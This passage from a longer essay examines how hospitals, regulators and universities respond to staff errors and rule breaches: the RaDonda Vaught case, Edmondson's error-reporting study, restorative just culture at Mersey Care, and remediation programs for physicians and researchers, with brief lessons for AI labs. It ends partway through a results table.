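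Another nurse found the leftover packaging and showed Vaught that she had given the wrong drug. Vaught hurried to the doctors trying to revive Murphey, told them what she had done and made a full report to the hospital within hours, according to an Associated Press story that KFF Health News summarised. Murphey died the next day. A timeline from UTCLE, a provider of legal education, shows that the hospital dismissed Vaught on 3 January 2018 for not following the "five rights" of medication: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

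The hospital was much less open than its nurse. An official at the county medical examiner's office told federal investigators that a Vanderbilt doctor had attributed the death to bleeding in the brain and called talk of a medication error "hearsay". The office therefore did not investigate. Vanderbilt replied that it had reported the death promptly and in good faith, based on what it could confirm, but Vaught had given her own account a day before that report. The hospital also failed to report the error to regulators as required, and it reached a settlement that bars the family from publicly discussing the death, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* (2026).

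Federal inspectors arrived unannounced in the autumn of 2018 after receiving a complaint. In the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), they concluded that all of the hospital's patients were under immediate threat. Vanderbilt's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but did not explain how, or how often, staff should monitor a patient who had received one. The hospital rewrote the policy, retrained its clinical staff and promised weekly checks of patients' records for three months. In a statement printed in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018), Vanderbilt said it had reviewed the event when it happened. But it did not fix the gap in its monitoring policy for another eleven months, although Vaught's report had given managers good reason to look for it.

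Police arrested Vaught in 2019. The Tennessee Board of Nursing, which had not acted against her before the criminal case, revoked her licence in 2021. On 25 March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation and agreed to expunge the conviction if she completed probation (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). Smith noted that Vaught had no criminal record, had shown credible remorse and would never work as a nurse again.

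### The argument over recklessness

Prosecutors accused Vaught of recklessness, not of intending harm. They based their case on the override, which they said had let her get round a safeguard, and on the signs she missed afterwards. She overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings that she was withdrawing a paralysing drug. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix. To fill the syringe, she had to look directly at a cap that read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". The district attorney's office described the case as an indictment of one careless nurse, not of her profession.

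The override is the weakest part of this argument. Vaught testified that Vanderbilt was telling nurses to use overrides because a new records system kept delaying the cabinets, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. Other nurses confirmed at the trial that they could use overrides to bypass delays. Michael Cohen of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices said that overrides were common at other hospitals too, but that an override should not have made vecuronium so easy to obtain. Almost any of Vaught's colleagues would have used an override, so she passes the substitution test for that step.

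The missed warnings are harder to excuse. A nurse who sees pop-ups all day may click through five without reading them, but Vaught should have stopped when she found herself preparing a powder instead of the liquid she expected. She told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and that a trainee had distracted her. If so, she failed to see the danger rather than choosing to ignore it. The jury seems to have reached the same view on the homicide charge. Tennessee law defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a serious risk, while criminal negligence only requires failing to perceive a risk that an ordinary person would have noticed. On Marx's scheme, Vaught's conduct was therefore human error or at worst at-risk behaviour, and neither calls for punishment.

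That does not mean Vaught should have gone straight back to work. Matthew Garvey, a nurse who trained and worked with her and now plans to defend nurses in similar cases, told KFF Health News that he would have dismissed her too, and that the nursing board should have acted immediately. Supervised retraining, which regulators often arrange for doctors, was another option. Either response would have protected patients. Vaught had already lost her licence when she was convicted of homicide, so it is hard to see what the conviction added.

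Nurses' organisations objected more to Vaught's prosecution than to her dismissal. The American Nurses Association warned that treating medical errors as crimes could discourage reporting and efforts to improve care. ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* called the conviction a travesty of justice that threatened patient safety. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, a lead investigator testified that state investigators had found that Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state pursued penalties only against Vaught.

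Outcome bias probably also played a part. Two years after Murphey's death, another nurse used an override, searched by the first few letters of the drug's name and took out verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Versed. Cohen's institute considered the two incidents "strikingly similar". The second patient survived, and nobody prosecuted the nurse. The comparison is imperfect because she may have had fewer warnings than Vaught, since verapamil does not paralyse patients.

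The federal inspection made the error public in November 2018, before anyone charged Vaught, though a defender of the prosecution could point out that the trial brought out facts that the hospital's settlement had kept private. Makers of medicine cabinets also changed their software in response to the case, so that nurses must type up to five letters when they search during an override. But KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found later in 2022 that many hospitals still had the same weakness.

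### Reporting after the verdict

Nobody seems to have published a count of error reports from before and after Vaught's conviction, so its effect on reporting is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), who interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital in the months after the verdict for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. All eight thought the publicity might affect whether nurses report errors promptly. Several pointed out that Vaught's employer had dismissed her even though she had followed the reporting rules. Some had themselves been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

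This last finding is the most worrying because it shows how a hospital can teach its staff to hide errors even when no one is prosecuted. Most nurses will at some point have to decide whether to report a late dose, though few will ever face a homicide charge. Still, Dekeseredy and colleagues recruited partly by word of mouth and asked directly about a case that had upset the profession. They also say their paper helps to "quantify" the concerns about reporting, but eight interviews cannot do that.

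Other accounts are about how nurses work more than what they report. Gabe Wardi, a critical care specialist in San Diego, told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable percentage of nurses had changed how they practised. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, said she would no longer override the medication cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. Avoiding overrides may prevent some mix-ups and delay some urgent treatment, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

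Fear among nurses also predates the case. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses expected to be blamed for system failures even before the verdict. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a Washington State survey conducted after an earlier publicised error by a nurse who died by suicide in 2011. Half of the nurses surveyed thought an error would count against them, and nearly a third hesitated to report one. A high level of fear in 2022 therefore does not show that Vaught's conviction caused it.

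A 2024 Kentucky law may make better evidence possible. The state's legislature voted unanimously to give healthcare workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors. Researchers could compare error reports in Kentucky and neighbouring Tennessee from before and after the law. They might find little change, however, because prosecutions are so rare that the law hardly reduced most nurses' risk, and it does not stop hospitals from dismissing staff.

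### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Some of the best evidence on openness and errors came from research into a different question. In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard joined a larger study of medication errors, expecting to find that well-led units made fewer of them. She published the opposite result in 1996. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the details.

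The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire on leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had not seen either set of results, observed and interviewed staff in each unit, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

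Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager had higher recorded error rates. The rank correlation between error rates and the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 an exact match. The other researcher's ranking of units by openness also closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most open unit, the manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Another nurse said a mistake had left her feeling like "a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

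Edmondson concluded that staff under more open managers were more willing to reveal their errors. Two further results support her conclusion. Drug harm that did not result from a mistake had no relation to leadership. If well-led units had simply been giving more drugs to sicker patients, they would probably have had more of this harm too. The correlation with coaching was also 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, which is what one would expect if good managers made people more willing to report errors.

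But eight units is a small sample, and a gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily arise by chance. The most direct measure, staff's own willingness to report, had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, but this was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. She thought open units might actually make fewer errors, but her data could not show it.

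Even so, her result suggests that raw counts of reported errors are as misleading for comparing hospital units as they are for tracking aviation safety over time. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 5, while another makes 12 and reports 9. The second unit looks almost twice as dangerous, although its patients are safer. If the hospital then praises the first unit's manager, other managers will learn that their figures improve when staff don't report errors. The second unit can also learn from nine errors, while the first can learn from only five. In Edmondson's study, the better-led units also caught more errors before they reached a patient, which is easier when people can question each other's work.

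An AI lab that compared its teams by how many breaches they reported would have the same problem. Edmondson found large differences between units in the same hospital and attributed them to small groups and their managers. A lab-wide policy of openness may therefore mean little to a researcher whose team leader humiliates people.

### Surveys of fear and willingness to report

Since Edmondson's study, most researchers have asked staff about reporting rather than counted reports. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies published since 2021 on how organisations treat staff after an incident. Forty measured distress or recovery, and one measured whether staff disclosed errors. None followed staff over time to see whether their employer's response affected how often they reported incidents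 or spoke up. Staff were generally less distressed in supportive and non-punitive workplaces, but the reviewers warned against assuming that this made patients safer.

The surveys show that fear is common. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, published in October 2026, surveyed 232 nurses who had failed to report some of their own contacts with patients' blood. About 45 per cent strongly agreed that they had feared blame or looking careless, even though they were the ones at risk of infection. Asked for their single main reason, 32 nurses chose a long or complicated process, 29 chose fear of blame, and 29 chose not knowing how to report. These numbers are too close to rank, but they suggest that a promise of leniency will achieve less than hoped if reporting is slow or complicated. Asked what would help, 59 per cent chose an explicit no-blame policy, and almost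 as many chose anonymous or confidential reporting.

Staff fear other people's opinions as well as formal punishment. *The mediating role of power distance and fear of negative evaluation*, a June 2026 survey of 705 doctors and nurses in Istanbul, examined this fear. Just over half had witnessed a medical error in the past year, but only 4.5 per cent had a positive attitude to reporting errors. The doctors feared a bad opinion more than the nurses did. In one study cited in a 2025 review, *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 53 per cent of nurses said that co-workers had blamed them for an error. A waiver like the FAA's protects people from a regulator but cannot stop colleagues from thinking less of them.

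*Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review of research in Ethiopia, gives one of the few estimates of how much fear of punishment affects error reporting. Across four studies, the odds of reporting errors were 0.40 times as high among staff who feared administrative sanctions as among other staff. If half of the unafraid staff report errors, about 29 per cent of the fearful staff do. But the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.76, which in the same example means between 4 and 43 per cent. The interval is also symmetrical around the estimate, which suggests that the reviewers averaged the odds ratios directly instead of taking logarithms first, which is the usual method. Training had a larger estimated effect, with odds 3.25 times as high among trained staff, although results varied widely across the eight studies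 behind that figure.

Surveys like these are weak evidence of cause and effect. People who are unhappy at work may both describe their managers as punitive and say that they would not report an error, even if neither opinion affects the other. What people say they would do can also differ from what they do, in either direction. A nurse who fears punishment may still report an error because she thinks it is her duty, and a nurse who supports reporting may never find the time. The surveys make it likely that fear keeps some people silent, but a manager could not use them to predict how much reporting would fall after a dismissal.

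### Dekker's restorative alternative

Sidney Dekker argues that just culture itself helps to create this fear. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019), a study he co-wrote, argues that people who expect managers to judge how blameworthy they were hold back bad news or adjust their story. Just-culture schemes also tend to take the fairness of the rules for granted, according to the study. And since managers still decide which acts count as reckless, people with more power have more say in that decision.

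Vaught's case shows why it matters who has the power to draw the line. Prosecutors saw the override as proof of recklessness, though her colleagues saw it as normal practice. The hospital chose to treat the death as one nurse's failure to follow the five rights, when the main alternative was to examine its own cabinets and policies. That conflict of interest makes an employer a poor judge of where the line should fall.

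Dekker would replace the question of blame with three others: who was hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need? Patients, families, the staff member and others affected answer these together. Accountability then means giving an honest account and doing what is necessary next. The staff member may report the error, explain it to the family and apologise. The aim is for the staff member to return to work among colleagues.

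After Murphey's death, her family needed the truth and would probably have wanted the freedom to talk about it, and Vanderbilt could have given them both. Vaught apologised to the family at her sentencing, more than four years after the error. But the hearing also exposed a difficulty with the restorative approach, because asking people what they need doesn't settle what to do when their needs conflict. Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, while Murphey's widower wanted the maximum sentence.

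Under this approach, a manager or panel must still draw a line and decide whether someone who has made a dangerous error can keep working safely. Dekker's questions improve that decision by focusing it less on guilt and more on future risk. A restorative meeting also depends on everyone's good faith, so it would be a weak response to an employee who had deliberately sold a company's secrets.

Dekker's first question, who has been hurt, is hard for AI labs to answer because many of their breaches have no obvious victim. If a researcher disables the logging on an experiment and nothing goes wrong, nobody has been hurt. The lab could instead ask who bore the risk, and what colleagues need in order to trust the experiment's results. But these questions are about a possible harm, and the researcher and her managers may disagree about it.

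### Mersey Care

The best-known trial of Dekker's approach took place at Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust with about 8,000 staff that provides mental health and community services around Liverpool. In 2014 its managers were disciplining many people. They first tried to make the process faster and better, but this did not reduce the number of cases. More than half of the disciplinary actions ended with no case to answer, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the NHS in England.

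The trust began with a discreet pilot in one division, its workforce director, Amanda Oates, told the health managers' union MiP (*Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*). Over 18 months it replaced many investigations with conversations between the people involved in an incident. Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, rewrote policies in less accusatory language, and shortened the deadline for a first review from five working days to 72 hours. Volunteers promoted the new approach at the trust's sites, and staff could get counselling after a serious incident.

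Kaur and colleagues found that disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for counselling increased from an average of 283 a year to 378, which the researchers took as a sign that staff felt safer asking for help. They estimated that the approach saved the trust about £2.5 million.

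Later figures are more dramatic. NHS England (2019) published the trust's own claim that disciplinary investigations had fallen by 54 per cent in two years, while the workforce more than doubled. Northumbria University (2020) put the fall since 2016 at 85 per cent for investigations and 95 per cent for suspensions. These falls show that managers changed their behaviour. But managers had decided to investigate and suspend fewer people, so the figures are weak evidence of whether staff became more honest or patients safer.

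The increase in reports is more relevant, but Kaur and colleagues measured it from 2014, and the new approach began in 2016, so some of the rise must have come before it. They also assumed, without an independent count, that the number of incidents stayed about the same, and they didn't compare Mersey Care with another trust. Staff turnover also began to fall in early 2015, before the new approach, and Mersey Care was taking part in a national programme to retain staff.

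The financial estimate is even less reliable. Kaur and colleagues corrected the trust's costs for inflation, acquisitions and one unusual charge, and the table gives the results in millions of pounds.

| Financial year | Salaries | All operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 157 | 212 |
| 2015/16 | 157 | 220 |
| 2016/17 | 143 | 218 |
| 2017/18 | 154 | 216 |

Salary costs fell sharply in 2016/17 and then mostly recovered. The average for the last two years is about £9 million below the average for the first two. The researchers converted this into a saving of £4 million a year, apparently by treating an annual difference as a two-year total. They added about £1 million in lower legal and termination costs and credited half of the combined sum, roughly £5 million, to the new culture. They called this conservative but gave no evidence for choosing half. The savings they could link to particular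 changes were much smaller, at about £50,000 a year for paid suspensions and £110,000 for sickness. The trust claimed £1.7 million from suspensions and temporary cover alone, and it is not clear how to reconcile the two estimates.

The evaluators were also close to their subject. According to NHS England's *Creating and maintaining a restorative ‘Just and Learning’ culture*, Oates led the change and the chief executive, Joe Rafferty, supported it. Both co-wrote the evaluation. The evaluators interviewed executives and other senior staff, including the holders of Oates's and Rafferty's posts, but not front-line clinicians, who had the most to fear from the old system. According to the paper, the researchers had no role in putting the new culture into practice, but the ombudsman says that Dekker helped to design the pilot. Another evaluator worked at Northumbria University, which later ran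 courses on the method with the trust.

None of this means that the approach failed. The trust was probably right to start fewer disciplinary cases, since most of the people it used to bring them against had no case to answer, and it reported that staff survey results on safety improved from year to year. NHS England (2021) warned that trust between managers and employees can take time to build and needs sustained leadership. Mersey Care missed an opportunity when it piloted the approach in a single division. If it had counted errors independently there and in its other divisions before extending the approach, it could have learned whether people who no longer feared suspension reported more of their mistakes.

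## Remediation programs for doctors and scientists

Mersey Care sharply reduced its disciplinary cases, but an employer that stops punishing people may still need some of them to change how they work. Employers usually attempt this through remediation. American medicine has programs for doctors who are addicted or who mistreat colleagues, and in 2013 a university opened one for scientists who had broken research rules. The best evidence is on addiction, but of these problems, addiction is the least similar to a breach of protocol at an AI lab.

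### How a physician health program works

McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008), in *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, estimate that 10 to 12 per cent of American physicians develop a drug or alcohol problem. In the 1970s doctors began volunteering to help addicted colleagues, and their groups grew into physician health programs, which work under the authority of state licensing boards. A program takes a doctor through six steps:

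1. A colleague, a hospital or the licensing board refers the doctor. In the 2008 study, a board, hospital, insurer or other agency had formally ordered 55 per cent of the doctors to take part. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the others to join, with formal action as the implied alternative.
2. The program assesses whether the doctor really has a problem.
3. The doctor signs a contract to complete treatment and about five years of monitoring. Nobody reports the doctor or takes further action as long as he or she complies.
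4. A specialist clinic provides the treatment. Most doctors (78 per cent) spent an average of 72 days in residential care, followed by months of evening sessions. Those who made good progress could return to supervised work about six months after starting.
5. The doctor phones the program every working day to find out whether to give a urine sample. Tests take place about four times a month at first and once or twice a month later. Laboratories typically look for 20 substances, and monitors visit the doctor's workplace unannounced.
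6. After a positive test, the program usually reassesses the doctor, tests more often or intensifies the treatment. Only 42 per cent of programs told the licensing board, a hospital or another body at this stage. After a second positive test they almost always reported the doctor to the board, which could restrict, suspend or revoke the licence.

The steps resemble the progressive discipline that arbitrators look for, except that the doctor also gets help. The contract works much like the reduced penalties in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because the doctor accepts a guaranteed burden to avoid the risk of a much larger one.

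The average program looked after 65 to 75 doctors for about $521,000 a year, or roughly $7,500 each. Most of the money came from a surcharge of about $23 on every physician's licence fee. Doctors and their insurers paid another $5,000 to $40,000 for treatment.

### Five-year results for 904 physicians

McLellan and colleagues examined the records of all 904 physicians whom 16 state programs admitted for substance problems between September 1995 and September 2001. Alcohol was the main problem for half of them and opiates for just over a third. The results cover 802 physicians because the researchers lost track of 102 who moved out of their program's state during the study.

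| Situation after five years | Completed contract | Had contract extended | Failed to complete | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or practising medicine | 477 | 97 | 15 | 589 |
| Licensed or working outside clinical practice | 13 | 12 | 17 | 42 |
| Retired or left voluntarily | 7 | 3 | 18 | 28 |
| Licence revoked | 9 | 14 | 64 | 87 |
| Died | 3 | 0 | 27 | 30 |
| Unknown | 6 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 515 | 132 | 155 | 802 |

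The first two rows add up to 631 doctors, or 79 per cent, who still had a licence or a job. This figure leaves out 102 doctors who moved. Of these, 78 had transferred to another state's program, generally in good standing, but 24 left without telling anyone, possibly to escape monitoring. The success rate would fall to 70 per cent if all 102 had later lost their careers, and to 78 per cent if only the 24 had.

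The drug-test results need a larger correction. McLellan and colleagues report that 81 per cent of doctors never tested positive, but they counted only the 647 who completed their contracts or had them extended. This leaves out the 155 who failed, including 48 who lost their licences after a serious relapse. Of all 802 doctors, 521 (65 per cent) stayed in the program and never tested positive.

Even some of those 521 may have relapsed without being detected. The doctors averaged 94 tests over 56 months, and a urine test for alcohol itself usually detects only very recent drinking. The programs recorded ten incidents of substance use at work or on call and one of harm to a patient, but the researchers warn that the records contain only the problems that somebody noticed.

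The table also doesn't show that dropping out caused the deaths. Nearly all of the doctors who died are in the column for failure, but 22 of them counted as failures because they died during the program.

Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues (2008) found similar results in a smaller study, *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme*, which followed 100 doctors in Ontario. Of these, 71 had no known relapse, and another 14 completed the program after relapsing. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* summarises a review by Weenink and colleagues, in which 14 further studies reported abstinence rates of 56 to 86 per cent for physicians. Most doctors who enter these programs evidently do well, though it is less clear how much of this is due to the programs.

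### Coercion, conflicts of interest and missing controls

Critics object that doctors do not really consent to treatment when the alternative is losing their licence. A doctor who thinks the diagnosis is wrong still risks that loss by refusing the contract. The programs also offered little choice of treatment. About 95 per cent of treatment followed the 12 steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, which refer to God. Only one doctor received methadone, a standard medicine for opiate addiction.

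McLellan and colleagues defend the pressure by arguing that without the programs, boards could only punish. Colleagues might then be less willing to refer an addicted doctor, and boards less willing to impose harsh sanctions, so more addicted doctors might keep treating patients. This is a good argument for offering treatment along with the threat, and it matches what nurses say about reporting errors. But treatment does not help a misdiagnosed doctor, who needs a second opinion from someone outside the program.

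Another objection is that a clinic profits from finding a problem if it both assesses doctors and sells the treatment. The conflict remains if the programs send doctors to such a clinic for assessment, although they can reply that they are funded mainly by licence fees and do not treat anyone themselves.

The research has a similar weakness. Skipper, one of the study's four authors, worked for Alabama's program. Each program's own staff collected the data, although the researchers trained and supervised them. The study also included only the 16 programs that had suitable electronic records, so these may have been among the best funded or best led.

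The most serious weakness in the evidence is that there was no control group. McLellan and colleagues point out that 40 to 60 per cent of ordinary patients relapse within six months of addiction treatment. But doctors usually have better incomes, longer treatment and a career to protect, so they might have done better even without five years of urine tests. The researchers accept that their evidence cannot prove whether the programs are appropriate, too harsh or too permissive.

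They argue that responding to a first relapse with more treatment is sensible, because only 26 per cent of the 126 doctors who tested positive did so again. This figure also leaves out the doctors who failed the program, some of them because of serious relapses. A better test would compare how often doctors relapsed again in programs that told an outside body about the first positive test and in programs that did not.

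### Vanderbilt's talk over coffee

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which dismissed RaDonda Vaught within days of her fatal error, also developed the best-known graduated program for doctors who shout at colleagues, bully them or treat them with contempt. The program has two reporting systems, one for patients and one for co-workers, according to *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*.

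After a report of less serious behaviour, a trained colleague invites the doctor for coffee and describes the complaint without threatening punishment. *Retrospective analysis of factors influencing the implementation of a program* explains that the aim is to let doctors reflect and correct themselves. If the behaviour is severe or continues, the hospital responds more formally and can eventually take away the doctor's right to treat patients there.

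The first step, a conversation with a colleague, is appropriate when the evidence is weak. A single complaint may be unfair, and a hospital would need to investigate before it could justly reprimand anyone. But a colleague can pass on the complaint without deciding whether it is true. The conversation also takes little effort, and it may be the first time anyone has told a senior surgeon how he sounds to a junior nurse.

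*The politics and ethics of hospital infection prevention and control* reports that the first talk is "apparently sufficient" in most cases, and that the approach has reduced bullying, patient complaints and poor hygiene practices. A manager would want to know how many doctors improved after each step, because a second or third friendly talk may achieve very little. *Interventional strategies for the management of the disruptive physician*, a systematic review, found only seven studies of ways to deal with disruptive doctors, most of them small, retrospective and largely anecdotal.

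A fall in complaints after a talk also may not mean that the talk worked. Suppose that the doctors at a hospital each receive one complaint a year on average, purely by chance. A few will receive four in a bad year, and most of those will receive fewer the next year even if nobody talks to them. Complaints may also fall because the doctor has worked out who made them and colleagues are now afraid to complain again. To rule out chance, a hospital could delay the talk for a random half of the doctors with several complaints. To check whether colleagues are afraid to complain, it could survey them anonymously.

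### Poor skill and repeat sanctions

Evidence on retraining doctors with poor clinical skills is harder to find. Half of the 38 studies in Weenink and colleagues' review of remediation concerned substance use. Yet poor practice is a common reason for discipline. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), a study by Washington State's medical commission, found that negligence, incompetence and substandard care together made up about a third of the causes of discipline in the state.

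In principle, poor skills should be easier to remedy than addiction, because an examiner can test a doctor before and after the training. But passing the test shows only that the doctor can do the work properly, and the doctor may still go back to old habits under pressure.

More is known about how often doctors are sanctioned again. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022) cites figures showing that boards sanctioned 9.7 per cent of doctors again after a mild sanction and more than 20 per cent after a medium or severe one. The figures appear to come from a 2007 study by Grant and Alfred. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, that study found that state medical boards imposed very different sanctions for similar violations. Grant and Alfred recommended rehabilitating doctors who could improve and revoking the licences of those who kept incurring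 penalties.

These figures do not show that severe sanctions make doctors worse. Boards presumably give the heaviest sanctions to the doctors most likely to reoffend, and may watch them more closely afterwards. Severe sanctions may also come with more conditions, and breaking one is itself an offence. In Washington, 48 per cent of repeat discipline was for failing to comply with an earlier order.

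Washington's overall rate was much lower. Between 2008 and 2020 the commission disciplined 975 doctors and physician assistants, 66 of them (6.8 per cent) more than once. The true rate is probably higher, because somebody first disciplined in 2019 had little time to reoffend. The commission's totals are also inconsistent. With 66 people disciplined at least twice, there should have been at least 1,041 disciplinary events, but it counted 1,011.

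The commission found that doctors disciplined more than once had received an average of 3.2 complaints before their first sanction. More than half of them practised alone, compared with 7 per cent of clinicians in the state. The commission suggested that isolated doctors are less aware of professional norms, and proposed a confidential conversation with any doctor who had received three complaints. Vanderbilt takes a similar approach but acts much sooner.

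*Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* shows how much the recidivism rate depends on what researchers count as a repeat offence. PBI Education, a company that runs ethics courses for disciplined clinicians, followed 210 of its California graduates for six to eleven years. Six (2.9 per cent) repeated the original offence and 14 (6.7 per cent) committed a different one. Another 28 came back before their regulator for other reasons, such as giving up their licence rather than going through the disciplinary process. The rate therefore ranges from 3 to 23 per cent.

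PBI had an interest in the lower figure and left out people who failed its courses. It also had to exclude 87 graduates because no public document explained why they had taken the course. But some repeat offences are trivial. One clinician violated an order by missing a single sample collection because the laboratory had closed early.

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revoking a licence when a doctor repeatedly commits lesser offences, especially after remediation. It adds that boards need good records of complaints, including those that led to no action. Informal talks are harder to handle this way, because a doctor may treat a recorded talk as a disciplinary hearing. But without a record, a manager may have the same first conversation with a doctor repeatedly. A hospital could record only the date and subject,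 and tell the doctor that this is all it records.

### A program for scientists who broke research rules

The Professionalism and Integrity in Research Program, at Washington University in St Louis, is the closest match to what an AI lab would need. Its founder, the psychologist and ethicist James DuBois, noticed that universities could fire a researcher for fabricating data or send a reminder about a late form, but had little to offer for cases in between. *The Professionalism and Integrity in Research Program* (DuBois, Chibnall and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of such cases, including repeatedly failing to get signatures on consent forms and publishing false data, apparently without meaning to deceive.

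The first 39 participants came from 24 institutions between 2013 and 2015. Nearly half were full professors, and 90 per cent led research projects. The most common violations were failing to supervise a laboratory, breaking rules on consent and recruitment, plagiarising, and mistreating research animals.

Employers normally require researchers to attend the program as part of a negotiated plan. DuBois told the journalist Chris Lo that he knew of only one person who had referred himself. The worst offenders rarely attend, because their employers have already dismissed them. The program also turns away anyone whose difficulties stem from an untreated addiction or mental disorder.

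Some participants have not committed misconduct. In *Staying in the lines*, a 2022 feature in the university's own magazine, Liebendorfer describes a professor he calls Louis, whom a graduate student accused of fabricating data for a conference proposal. An inquiry cleared Louis of misconduct but found gaps in his knowledge of research ethics, and his university made the program a condition of staying in good standing. He later said that most professors would benefit from it, but at first he thought it was ridiculous that he had to go, which shows how easily people take remediation for punishment.

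DuBois and colleagues found that participants had usually lapsed because they had taken on too much, had not made compliance a priority, were unsure of the rules or had communicated badly. All four causes are plausible at an AI lab rushing to release a model. DuBois told Liebendorfer that universities want researchers to have "the creativity of an artist and the detail orientation of an accountant", a combination few people have.

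These explanations come partly from the participants, who have a reason to blame being busy rather than being careless. But DuBois provides some independent support in *Understanding Research Wrongdoing*, which describes interviews with 52 researchers whose institutions had nominated them as both productive and honest. These researchers worked an average of 60 hours a week, less than the program's participants, and they held regular meetings and looked at the raw data themselves.

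More than half of the first participants were born outside the United States, nearly twice the share expected from the make-up of American research faculties. In a separate study of 203 researchers, those born in the United States were better at distinguishing serious regulatory violations from failures to live up to scientific ideals. Foreign-born researchers may therefore break more rules because nobody has explained which ones matter most. Universities may also be quicker to report or refer them, a possibility that Washington's medical commission raised about foreign-trained doctors. An AI lab that recruits worldwide should consider both explanations before deciding who needs retraining.

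The original program lasted three days and had three to eight participants, who had promised to keep the discussions confidential. On the first day, they discussed why they had gone into research, how bias and stress affect decisions, and how to manage stress. On the second, each described what had gone wrong, and the group worked out how to avoid it in future. On the third, they wrote a plan of a few specific actions, usually with dates. Two to four coaching calls followed over the next few months.

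The program teaches five strategies for making difficult decisions: seek help, manage emotions, anticipate consequences, recognise rules and test assumptions. Participants also learn ordinary management practices, including holding regular team meetings, writing down standard procedures and checking their own operations. One client's plan was largely to lead fewer projects at once, according to Liebendorfer.

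In 2021 the program replaced the workshop with about eight weeks of individual coaching by video. DuBois reports in *Leading a Lab* that by 2023 it had worked with 150 researchers from 70 institutions. Eighteen of those institutions had each sent three to eight people. They may have done so because they liked the results, but an institution that has sent eight researchers should also ask whether it is overloading them.

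Many scientists disliked the idea, asking why anyone should get a second chance when honest researchers were struggling to find jobs and funding, according to Science News' *Researcher rehab*. DuBois answers that the participants are talented people whom their employers want to keep. That is persuasive for someone who failed to supervise a busy laboratory, but less so for a plagiarist whose rival lost a grant.

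### Evidence on the scientists' program

DuBois and colleagues tested 24 of the first 39 participants before the workshop and again a week later. Their average score fell from 3.0 to 2.6 on a questionnaire measuring how far they made excuses, such as blaming others, for breaking research rules. Their average rose from 13.2 to 14.7 on a second questionnaire, which measured the quality of their decisions in research scenarios. Both changes were statistically significant, and each was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores differ.

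The decision test rewards the five strategies that the workshop teaches, so a higher score a week later may show only that participants remembered the lesson. Participants also knew that their employers had sent them to improve, but the researchers adjusted scores on the first questionnaire for people's tendency to present themselves well, and earlier research had found no relation between that tendency and scores on the second.

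About a year after the workshop, 20 participants returned an anonymous survey. They rated how often they did various things before the program and at the time of the survey, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (routinely).

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising rules and regulations | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Using standard procedures | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Training staff in compliance and quality | 3.0 | 4.3 |
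| Checking their own research operations | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Actively overseeing the team | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Managing emotional responses | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Communicating constructively | 4.0 | 4.2 |

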